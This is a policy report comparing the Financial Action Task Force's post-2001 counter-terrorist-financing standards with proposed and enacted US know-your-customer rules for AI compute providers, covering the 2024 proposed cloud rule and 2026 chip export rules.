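# Post-9/11 Counter-Terrorist-Financing Rules as a Template for Customer Checks by Compute Providers

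## Bank customer checks and rented computing power: the basics

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are laws that require a business, most notably a bank, to identify its customers before serving them and usually to keep monitoring them afterwards. Governments first wrote these rules to combat money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they extended the rules to cover terrorist financing, and most countries have since committed to them. Governments coordinated this through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that has no treaty basis and cannot pass laws.

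Since 2023, researchers have proposed similar checks for firms that rent out the computing power on which AI models run. If attackers caused mass harm with substantial help from an AI system, could governments use the FATF's method to make these firms verify their customers in nearly every country? US export rules already impose part of this duty by making customer checks against unauthorised remote use a condition for exporting certain AI chips.

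### Money laundering and terrorist financing

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look lawful. The *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA)/Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Examination Manual*, which the US bank regulators' joint council (the FFIEC) issues for bank inspectors, describes three steps. Placement brings the money into the financial system, for example through structuring, which means splitting a large amount of cash into deposits below the reporting limit. Layering moves the money through many accounts or transfers to make it hard to trace. Integration gives the money a plausible history, for instance through the purchase and resale of a house. The steps can overlap, and each tends to leave signs that a bank can notice, such as a small shop depositing more cash than it could earn, or a sum crossing several accounts in a few days for no commercial reason.

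Terrorist financing means providing or collecting money for terrorist acts or groups, whatever the money's origin. Some of it comes from extortion, kidnapping or the drug trade, and some from wages, family businesses, foreign governments or charitable donors who don't know where their money ends up. US regulators treat these lawful sources as a key difference between terrorist financiers and ordinary criminal organisations. Money launderers hide the criminal origin of their money, whereas terrorist financiers may start with lawful money and hide where it is going. Before the crime happens, the account's history can look entirely normal.

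The sums can also be tiny. In 2019 a man with ties to the Islamic State group attacked soldiers and police in northern Lebanon, killing several of them. He had bought his ammunition by selling his household furniture for about 1,000 dollars in cash, according to a case that Lebanon's financial investigators contributed to the FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025). No bank had a transaction to examine, and the sale would have looked ordinary to a bank that had handled it. Small cells and isolated individuals are funded mainly by income, savings and other lawful money, and the FATF calls such small lawful sums "intrinsically hard to detect". Its report recommends freezing the assets of the cells and individuals the authorities already know, and using local intelligence to find the rest.

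Financial checks work better against terrorists who spend a lot than against those who spend little. In a brochure on its first twenty years, the FATF conceded that a single planned attack is extremely hard to spot through the financial system, because it costs so little compared with the damage it does. It added that attacks account for only a fraction of what a terrorist organisation spends. Keeping a network going costs much more, and those larger flows are easier to find and cut off. The need for computing power varies in a similar way, since building a powerful AI model takes an enormous amount and asking a finished model a question takes very little.

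### What a bank's customer check is for

A customer check ties an account to a real person whom the police can find. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to identify the people behind transactions and keep records that investigators could follow and prosecutors could use in court. Checks are also useful before any crime occurs. A bank that knows a customer's name can compare it with lists of people it must not serve, and a bank that knows a customer's trade can notice account activity that doesn't fit it. Because one company can own another, the bank also has to look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the account. Lawyers call the whole process, from the first identity document to the monitoring of the account over time, customer due diligence. However, a would-be attacker with a genuine passport, a salary and no criminal record will pass.

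Governments give banks the job of checking customers because banks already deal with them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) classes banks as regulatory intermediaries, private firms that carry out part of the state's supervision. Airlines do the same when they verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, founded the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 because they were worried about drug money. Its founding text is a short paragraph in the section on drugs in the summit's economic declaration, according to a legal commentary on the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020*, and no treaty has replaced it. The FATF began with 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states. By April 1990 it had published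 forty recommendations on criminal law, bank supervision and cooperation between countries. After September 2001 it added the Special Recommendations on terrorist financing.

None of these recommendations binds a state under international law. The FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which ministers approved, states that it "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". To give the standards legal force, each country has to enact them through its own parliament or regulators, with some freedom to fit them to its legal system. A bank that skips a required customer check therefore breaks national law rather than an FATF rule.

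The FATF puts pressure on governments through peer review and public lists. Every member state commits to carry out the recommendations in full and to undergo mutual evaluation, in which officials from other countries grade its laws and how well they work. The FATF publishes the results, along with lists of countries that fall short. In the worst cases, it asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to business with those countries.

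The FATF, which runs this system, is small. Its members make decisions by consensus in a plenary that meets at least three times a year, so a determined minority can hold up decisions. The president comes from one of the members and serves for two years. The secretariat sits at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, and had about 70 staff according to an undated vacancy notice on the trade news site AML Intelligence. The FATF was formally a temporary body for three decades, and its members kept renewing its mandate until ministers made it open-ended in 2019.

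The FATF's membership has stayed small while the reach of its standards has grown. Its 2019 mandate lists 38 members, including the United States, China, Russia and two regional organisations. The members suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nine regional bodies, from the Caribbean to Central Africa, apply the same standards and review process to their own members. Together with the FATF, they covered more than 190 countries and territories in the most recent completed round of reviews, so a country can be reviewed against rules it had no vote on.

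### Compute, and what AI developers do with it

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, or AI accelerators, which perform many simple multiplications at once. Many of these chips were developed from the graphics processors in gaming computers. Developers of the most advanced models need tens of thousands of them in one data centre, a building with fast links between the chips, a large electricity supply and cooling.

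Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total is a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in thirty days. Real projects get less out of their chips because processors spend part of the time waiting for data. This calculation matters for customer checks because cloud companies bill for chips by the hour. Egan and Heim (2023) observe in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can therefore work out how much computation a customer has bought without looking at the customer's data or code.

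AI developers use compute in three main ways. The first is training, which builds a model. A program shows the model huge amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. This is the expensive part. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost 50 million dollars, and a finding that the compute used in training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010.

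Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, to fit it to a particular task or change its style. Because the model has already learned most of what it needs, the job may take a handful of chips for a few hours. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of fine-tuning can weaken or remove those refusals.

Inference means running a finished model to get answers. A single answer needs very little compute, but a company that serves millions of users needs a large fleet of chips around the clock. On an invoice, a big inference customer can look much like a customer who is training a new model. Egan and Heim suggest that a provider could often tell the two apart by how the chips are networked and the hours they run.

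### Who supplies compute, and who does not

A compute provider is a firm that lets customers use its AI chips remotely. The largest are the hyperscalers, cloud companies with data centres around the world, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in the United States and Alibaba and Tencent in China. Specialist firms such as CoreWeave mainly rent out AI chips. There are also many small providers, some with only a few hundred chips, and online marketplaces where owners of idle machines offer them to strangers. Resellers buy capacity from a bigger provider and sell it on in portions, so the bigger provider's customer is not the person using the chips. Banks face the same difficulty with customers who move money for others.

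Some AI companies own the chips they use. Meta, for example, runs much of its AI work in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues count such firms as their own compute providers, so that a company could not escape oversight by using its own chips instead of renting them.

They leave out services that offer only a ready-made model, which is how most people use AI. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is a customer of OpenAI, which uses the data centres of its compute suppliers. A customer check at the data centre would identify OpenAI but not the person typing. Only OpenAI could check that person.

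An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so anyone can copy, run and fine-tune it. The developer cannot take the copies back and does not see what people do with them. If a user rents chips to run the model, the compute provider may be the only company able to ask who that user is. If the model is small enough to run on the user's own machine, no compute provider is involved.

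### Who has drawn the comparison

Egan and Heim modelled their proposal to the US government on banks' customer checks. The checks would apply above a threshold of compute, and they pointed to the FATF as the body that made banks' checks consistent between countries. Microsoft had called for KYC rules in AI earlier that year. Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), named the FATF among the models for an international organisation that would certify whole countries, rather than single firms, as meeting AI standards. Heim and colleagues cited the FATF's standards more briefly, as a precedent for giving private firms a supervisory task. Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group, is the only one of these authors to write as a former insider. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), she argues that the FATF is a better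 model for AI than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure spread across the world. She does not discuss customer checks by compute providers.

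## From the attacks to a world standard in fifty days

The FATF issued its standards on terrorist financing on 31 October 2001, fifty days after the attacks of 11 September. Until then it had worked only on money laundering. Two decisions made elsewhere gave the standards much of their weight. On 28 September the UN Security Council ordered every country to act against terrorist financing, and on 26 October President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave the US Treasury new ways to put pressure on foreign banks. The FATF's members met in Washington three days later.

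### The Security Council's order

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose measures that every UN member must carry out, though any permanent member can veto a proposed measure. The members had agreed on resolution 1373 in private before they met to adopt it. According to the official record of the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001), the session opened at 9.55 on a Friday evening and closed at 10. All fifteen members voted in favour and nobody made a speech.

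The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) gives the full text of the resolution, which required every state to criminalize providing or collecting money for terrorist acts and to freeze without delay the assets of people who commit or attempt them. States had to stop anyone on their territory from making money, economic resources or financial services available to such people. They also had to deny terrorists safe haven, prosecute them, help other countries' investigators and control their own borders. The Council set up a committee of all its members to monitor progress and called on every state to report within 90 days.

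*The Sources of International Norms and Standards*, a chapter by International Monetary Fund lawyers in a handbook on these laws, separates the paragraphs of Resolution 1373 that open with "decides", which bind states, from those that open with "calls upon", which only recommend. The duties on money, safe haven and prosecution are binding, while sharing intelligence and joining the anti-terrorism treaties are recommended. The lawyers doubted that the difference mattered much in practice, because the committee monitored compliance with the whole text. They also describe the resolution as quasi-legislative. Earlier Council measures had mostly answered a particular crisis or applied to people on a list, whereas Resolution 1373 set general rules against all terrorist financing, with no end date.

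No paragraph of the resolution mentions a bank asking for a customer's name. A government could formally comply by creating a new criminal offence and a power to freeze accounts. But a bank can't freeze a terrorist's account unless it knows whose account it is, so the order to freeze accounts depended on customer checks that other texts had to require.

### What the PATRIOT Act did to banks

The PATRIOT Act was a US law, but it reached foreign banks through their correspondent accounts. A bank holds such an account at another bank, usually abroad, to make payments in a foreign currency or in a country where it has no branch. A bank in Manila that sends dollars for its customers needs an account at a US bank, or at some other bank that has one.

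Section 326 required the Treasury to write minimum rules for identifying people who open accounts in the United States, and banks had to follow those rules from October 2003. A bank has to obtain the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, verify the customer's identity, keep a record and compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists.

Section 312 required US banks to look into the foreign banks for which they held correspondent accounts, and into large private accounts for wealthy foreigners. They had to look more closely at a foreign bank if it had an offshore licence, or if it came from a country that an intergovernmental body had listed as uncooperative on money laundering and the United States belonged to that body and agreed with the listing. The FATF had kept such a list since 2000. Congress therefore gave the FATF's list legal effect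 in the United States, although the FATF had no legal powers of its own.

Section 319 put the foreign bank's own money at risk. If a criminal deposits a million dollars with a bank abroad that keeps dollars in a correspondent account in New York, US prosecutors can seize a million dollars from that account without tracing any of it to the criminal. The foreign bank then has to recover the loss from its customer. The Treasury and the Attorney General can also subpoena records that the foreign bank keeps outside the United States. If the foreign bank neither complies nor contests the subpoena in court, they can notify its US bank, which then has ten business days to end the relationship.

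Section 311 goes furthest. The Treasury can declare a foreign country, bank or type of account a "primary money laundering concern". It can then require US banks to keep extra records or identify the accounts' owners, and as a last step forbid them to hold correspondent accounts for the target. For a bank with international business, this ban means losing direct access to the dollar.

These sections gave every foreign bank that needed dollars a commercial reason to know its customers, and gave its government a reason to care whether the country's other banks did too. They did not require any other country to change its laws.

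### The eight Special Recommendations

Officials from the FATF's 31 members and from 18 regional bodies and observer organisations attended the Washington meeting on 29 and 30 October. They adopted eight recommendations, which take up about two pages in International Information Programs' *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001), a US State Department release.

| | What each country should do | Bearing on customer identity |
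|---|---|---|
| I | Ratify the 1999 UN convention on terrorist financing and carry out resolution 1373 | Indirect: the convention contains a general duty to identify customers |
| II | Make terrorist financing a crime | None |
| III | Freeze terrorists' assets without delay and allow their confiscation | Indirect: banks must match customers to names |
| IV | Make banks report money they suspect of links to terrorism | Indirect: suspicion depends on knowing the customer |
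| V | Help other countries' investigations and refuse safe haven | None |
| VI | License or register informal money-transfer services and apply the rules for banks to them | Direct: extends customer checks to new businesses |
| VII | Keep the sender's name, address and account number with every wire transfer | Direct: passes identity along the payment chain |
| VIII | Review the law so that terrorists cannot misuse charities | Indirect: concerns who really controls a charity |

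Only Recommendations VI and VII deal directly with customer identity, and neither is about opening a bank account. Recommendation VI was aimed at networks such as hawala, in which a customer pays a broker in one city, a second broker pays the recipient in another, and the brokers settle later. Recommendation VII addressed payments that pass through several banks, only the first of which has met the sender.

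Members had to assess themselves against the eight recommendations by 31 December 2001 and commit to full compliance by June 2002. From that month the FATF would begin identifying countries with inadequate measures and discussing possible responses, including countermeasures. Jimmy Gurulé, the US Treasury official in charge of enforcement, told reporters that any measures would probably resemble the FATF's existing "name and shame" procedure for money laundering. He also raised the possibility of unspecified "economic consequences", according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Applauds FATF Action Against Terrorist Financing* (2001). Members had finished the first phase of their self-assessment by 1 February 2002, according to the OECD's *FATF Acts Against Terrorist Financing, Money Laundering and Non-cooperative Jurisdictions* (2002).

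The FATF invited all other countries to take part on the same terms. According to a Council of Europe document, it first gave them until 1 May 2002 to assess themselves, then extended the deadline to 1 September. In late March it published guidance notes for them that explained parts of the recommendations and the questionnaire. The notes listed, for example, the five Security Council resolutions that counted under Recommendation I, as Money Laundering Bulletin's *Terrorist financing* (2002) reported. More than 100 jurisdictions eventually returned the questionnaire, but outsiders had yet to check these descriptions of their own laws.

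### Customer checks were older than the attacks

Know-your-customer rules predate 11 September, although they are often traced to the attacks. The FATF's Forty Recommendations of 1990 already included a general duty for financial institutions to identify their clients from an official or other reliable document. At the time of the attacks, this duty was in Recommendation 10 of the FATF's 1996 revision, which also ruled out anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. Identity checks of this kind would not have exposed the hijackers, who opened their US accounts in their own names with their own passports.

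After the attacks, the checks were also meant to counter terrorist financing. The FATF was already revising its Forty Recommendations when it met in Washington, and in June 2003 it adopted a version that widened the identity check into full customer due diligence. That version also gave casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals, lawyers and accountants similar duties for some of their work. The FATF stated that the revised Recommendations applied to terrorist financing as well as money laundering.

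That revision came out 21 months after the attacks, following comments from non-member countries and the industries it affected. A compute regime would resemble it more than it would resemble the eight quick recommendations, because it too would require customer checks from businesses that had never had to make them.

### Why it went so quickly

The FATF already had a secretariat, members who knew each other, twelve years of work on money laundering and a way of reviewing countries, so it needed only to call an extra meeting. It took on terrorist financing because criminals and terrorist financiers move money by largely the same methods, its executive secretary Rick McDonell told UN officials in *Tackling terrorism financing* (McDonell 2012). The FATF decides by consensus, and it had few reluctant governments to persuade, since most of its 29 member governments in October 2001 were rich democracies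 friendly to the United States. Russia didn't join until 2003, and China didn't join until 2007.

The IMF and the World Bank, which assess countries' financial systems, had already been drafting a method for judging anti-laundering laws since early 2001. Within months they added the eight recommendations to the draft, according to *Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (Forget 2002), presented at an IMF seminar. The standards could then also be applied to countries outside the FATF.

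Much of the wording already existed too. France had proposed a treaty against terrorist financing in 1998, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1999 as the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism. Under the convention, a person commits an offence by wilfully providing or collecting funds, intending or knowing that they will pay for a terrorist act, even if nobody uses the money for one. Terrorist acts are the crimes in nine earlier treaties, on subjects such as hijacking and hostage-taking, and any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government. The convention also requires countries to make banks identify their customers, but in broad terms. Its more detailed rules, such as keeping records for five years, come from the Forty Recommendations, and countries only have to consider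 them.

When the attacks happened, too few states had ratified the convention for it to take effect. Resolution 1373 defined the crime of financing terrorism in wording that the IMF's lawyers call very close to the convention's. In effect, the Security Council imposed the core of the treaty on countries that had not ratified it. Ratifications then rose quickly, reaching 24 by 19 March 2002, enough for the convention to enter into force on 10 April. By the end of April 2003 it was in force among 80 states. The US Congress also had earlier work to draw on. Section 311 was based on a bill from 2000, and Senate investigators had published a critical report on correspondent banking in February 2001.

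American pressure is harder to measure, because the same governments were sympathetic. The United States hosted the FATF's meeting and had enacted sections 311 and 319 that same week. Gurulé claimed that the threat of public exposure had already led several countries to act against money laundering, and he expected it to work again. He was promoting the policy, but the threat was credible because foreign banks needed dollars.

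Opposition to customer checks had been strong until September 2001. In December 1998 US bank regulators proposed a rule that would have required banks to learn their customers' normal business and report departures from it. One of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, received about 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and the regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999. In October 2001 the Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1.

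Governments also agreed quickly because Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, which let states vote for it while disagreeing about who the terrorists were. The disagreement came back when one country asked another to freeze a suspect's assets. The IMF's lawyers noted that definitions of terrorism and legal protections for suspects varied from country to country, and that governments were often reluctant to share the facts behind their suspicions.

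### What exists for compute

No body comparable to the FATF of 2001 sets rules for compute providers. The UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and an international scientific panel that supplies evidence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that governments should use both to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council's expert group on technology is informal and first met six days before he spoke, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported. The channel could help the two governments talk after an attack, but they are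 not a standard-setting body.

Some of the 2001 texts would carry over. The convention's general definition of a terrorist act doesn't depend on the weapon, so it would cover a mass killing planned with an AI system if the killers meant to intimidate people or coerce a government. It wouldn't cover an extortionist who wanted only money. Resolution 1373 already forbids making "economic resources" available to terrorists, and resolution 2253 of 2015, on Al-Qaida and the Islamic State group, expressly covers resources used for internet hosting. A government could argue that the same wording covers rented chips. But a ban on serving terrorists doesn't require a provider to find out who its customers are.

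No international standard requires compute providers to identify their customers, as Recommendation 10 requires of banks, though some US export rules now impose a version of that duty. In 2001 the FATF could write short rules for special cases, such as wire transfers, because the basic duty to identify customers was eleven years old and banks had staff to carry it out. The FATF's early months are therefore a fairer guide to how long a compute standard would take than the autumn of 2001. With sixteen members that broadly agreed, the FATF took nine months from its founding to publish the Forty Recommendations.

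The United States can use its control over exports of advanced AI chips much as it uses the dollar, but this leverage is weaker in one respect. A bank needs its correspondent account every day, and the Treasury can have it closed. A data centre that already owns its chips can keep renting them out after the supply stops, although it will fall behind as competitors get newer chips.

There is less international agreement now than in 2001. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft only affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and supported the panel and the dialogue. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies, and the EU objected that it tried to influence a separate UN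 process. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Russia's deputy ambassador, quoted in Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), presented it as a text for countries that want a digital future without dictation from certain states and corporations. The same month, around 100 countries failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) attributes the delay to Russia.

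### Could a resolution survive a veto?

Whether the Security Council could pass another resolution like 1373 depends mostly on what the resolution would require. China and Russia are more willing to use their vetoes against the United States than they were in 2001. In September 2026 they vetoed a US draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran that had 11 votes in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Even a non-binding statement on terrorism for the 25th anniversary of the attacks, which would be the Council's first in five years, needed tense talks over its wording on new technology, according to an earlier edition of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

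China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in November that states should stop terrorist groups from exploiting new technology. In the same speech, reported in Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), he opposed technological barriers and the overuse of national security as a justification. China could probably accept a resolution that told every state to criminalise knowingly supplying terrorists with computing power. It would almost certainly veto one that endorsed American limits on who may buy or rent chips. A resolution requiring all providers to verify their customers falls between the two, and its chances would depend on whether Beijing saw it as a counter-terrorism measure or as a way for Washington to identify Chinese customers.

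The Council has passed a measure of this intermediate kind before. Resolution 1540 of April 2004 required every state to enact controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their materials away from terrorists. The Council adopted it unanimously, but seven months after Bush proposed it and without an attack to speed up the process.

The identity of the attackers would matter as much as the wording. Every permanent member could condemn Al-Qaida, but if the attackers had used a Chinese open-weight model on American servers, or had links to a government, at least one member would have a reason to dispute the facts. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and has no good way to settle responsibility when AI systems obscure it. The paper concludes that the permanent members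 do not now agree enough to create even a dedicated body on AI. That conclusion describes ordinary politics, though, and a massacre could change that quickly, as it did in 2001.

### Who could adopt a standard in weeks

A Security Council resolution could come within days, but it would be poorly suited to detailed rules on hours of chip use or proof of identity. In 2001 the Council ordered states to act, and the FATF supplied most of the detail. The FATF could meet again at short notice, and since 2003 it has gained some experience with businesses that aren't banks. But those businesses handle or move money, while a compute provider sells a service, so members would have to extend the FATF's mandate much further than they did in 2001. China is also now a member, and the FATF works by consensus.

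The G7 is the most likely candidate. It is small, it founded the FATF, and it includes the United States, home to the largest cloud companies outside China. Within weeks of an attack, its leaders could endorse a short text and then invite other countries to join on equal terms. The text might require compute providers to identify their large customers and to make resellers pass on the identity of theirs. US chip exports would give other countries a reason to accept. Chinese cloud companies would remain outside unless China joined.

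## Customer checks that compute providers already face

A G7 government that needed draft rules on compute customers within weeks of an attack would find most of them already written in the United States. Since 2021 US presidents and agencies have ordered, proposed and abandoned several versions, and in 2026 they brought two into force. Russian hacking prompted the earliest and competition with China the latest, and none followed a terrorist attack.

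### Why renting out chips did not count as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over the internet fell outside its rules, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a provider rents out a chip, the chip stays with the provider, and the customer only sends in a task and gets back a result. BIS took a similar view of software, allowing a company to let foreigners use a program on its US server as long as they couldn't download the program or obtain its code.

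For years this had few consequences. Then, in October 2022, the United States barred Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its most advanced products to Chinese companies, and it widened the ban a year later. Chinese companies could still rent these chips. Allison and Triolo suggested in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024) that renting might even be the easier way to train an advanced model.

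Export law did not cover renting computing power, so presidents who wanted to know who was renting it relied on the International Economic Emergency Powers Act. This 1977 law lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and it is the legal basis for most US sanctions.

### The orders of 2021 and 2023

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order followed the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into the networks of the US and allied governments, partly by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed. Allison and Triolo report that work on the rules stalled early in Joe Biden's presidency after the industry objected.

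Biden revived the idea in his October 2023 executive order on AI, under which cloud companies would also have to report when a foreigner used their servers to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a model counted as large if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would need more than three years to do that much work, so the duty concerned only the biggest projects.

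Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to collect reports on training but left Trump's own 2021 order on customer identity in place.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

The most complete text that any government has written on customer checks by compute providers is a rule proposed by the Department of Commerce (2024). It would have applied to every American company renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It set no minimum size and covered free trials.

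Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme, the term US banks use for their own checks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to obtain a name, an address, the places from which the customer would use the service, the means of payment, an email address and a telephone number. It would also have had to record the internet addresses from which the customer connected and the time of each connection. For a company, it would have had to identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control or held at least 25 per cent. The provider would have had to verify these identities from documents or by other means, decide in advance when it would refuse or close an account it could not verify, and keep the records for two years after the account closed.

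American customers were exempt if all their beneficial owners were also American. A provider would still have had to question every new customer to some extent to find out who was American. An American planning an attack at home would have faced no further checks after answering truthfully.

An American provider had to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran an identification programme of the same standard, and had to give the Department a copy within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a fault in its programme, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. US banks have a comparable responsibility for the foreign banks that hold correspondent accounts with them.

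For training runs, the provider had 15 days to report any transaction that it knew could result in a foreigner training a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The report had to include:

- the customer's identity and beneficial owners;
- the estimated number of operations and the start and end dates;
- the type of chip;
- how the customer protected the finished model from theft, and any security breaches in the previous four years.

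The Department left the exact definition of a large model to later notices, so that it could change the threshold without rewriting the rule.

The proposal also contained a version of section 311 of the PATRIOT Act, under which the US Treasury can cut foreign banks off from American ones. The Commerce Secretary could forbid American providers to open or keep accounts for a named foreign person, or for people in a named foreign country, if there were reasonable grounds to think they were using American servers for cyberattacks. The drafters adapted section 311's phrase "primary money laundering concern" into "primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern". They limited the power more tightly than section 311 does. The Secretary would have to publish a written decision after considering the harm to lawful business and to American providers' competitiveness. Each measure would lapse after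 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would have at least 180 days before they had to comply.

A provider could gain an exemption from the identity checks by showing the Secretary that it was good at catching abuse. It would need a programme, approved by its board or a senior manager, for recognising and responding to warning signs such as forged documents or abnormal account use. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider helped police investigations and shared threat data with competitors. The exemption did not cover the reports on training. For rules aimed at attackers, this alternative may be as useful as the identity checks, since a person with a genuine passport can still use an account suspiciously.

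Each violation could have cost 250,000 dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison.

### What stood in the proposal's way

Allison and Triolo, two consultants who advise companies on technology policy, reviewed the proposal on 29 April 2024, the day public comments closed. They wrote that a cloud provider already has its customers' names, addresses and payment details, and can see when somebody uses a great deal of capacity. The Department also wanted providers to find out things they do not normally know, such as how a customer trains or tests a model and whether thieves have broken into the customer's systems. A provider would have to rely on the customer for those facts, which a dishonest customer could falsify and an honest one might regard as trade secrets. Allison and Triolo doubted whether the information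 would be enough for officials to judge how dangerous a project was.

The rule's legal basis was also open to challenge. Some legal scholars had already criticised presidents for stretching emergency powers, and a successful lawsuit against the rule might have weakened the rest of the US sanctions system, which relies on the same law.

In Europe, the proposal revived older grievances about American access to data. A 2018 American law that helps US investigators obtain data from servers in other countries had caused an outcry in France, and many Europeans still resented the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that customer checks and reports on training threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo thought European governments might respond by favouring their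 own cloud companies.

Most of these objections concern the training reports and the sending of foreigners' data to Washington. They are weaker against a simple identity check, which requires little more information than a provider needs to send an invoice, although recording every connection would require much more. Allison and Triolo proposed that developers report to their national governments, which would exchange selected information under agreed rules, while cloud companies would confirm only that a customer had reported. They predicted that the complaints would not stop the rule. The Department planned to finish it by the end of 2024 but never did.

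### From cloud rules to chip rules

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups of countries. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries could buy limited quantities, and countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. The rule also controlled exports of some models' parameters. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS warned at the same time that supplying chips or computing services could already need a licence if the supplier knew they would be used to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This requirement covers the most dangerous customers, but a supplier that never learns what its customer intends does not violate it.

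Know-your-customer duties entered US chip law in January 2026, as part of a relaxation. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the near-automatic refusal of licences for sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS would now decide case by case, if the exporter met a list of conditions. One is that the Chinese buyer uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter has to obtain a description of those procedures and submit it to BIS. The users to keep out include:

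- military and military-intelligence bodies;
- anyone working on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons;
- people and companies on certain US sanctions lists, which include designated terrorists.

The exporter must also list any intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users unless BIS agrees.

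This is the only US measure on compute customers that names weapons of mass destruction and, by reference, terrorists among the uses and users to exclude. It is also hard to enforce, because it does not define what makes a procedure rigorous and BIS has to rely largely on a Chinese company's description of how it will keep out the Chinese military.

Congress has considered settling the 2009 question by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access to controlled chips as it does exports of the chips themselves. The House of Representatives passed it in September 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026.

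### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, without waiting for the bill, BIS released 132 pages of new rules under a 2018 export-control act that allowed it to skip the usual public comment period, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rules took effect three days later, though companies can comment on them until 19 January 2027.

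**The licence requirement.** BIS kept most of its old position that renting is not exporting, and regulated the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them between foreign countries or transfers them within one now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to certain customers. Those customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A company registered in Singapore with a Beijing parent therefore counts as Chinese, and the location of the data centre makes no difference. BIS decides on licences case by case.

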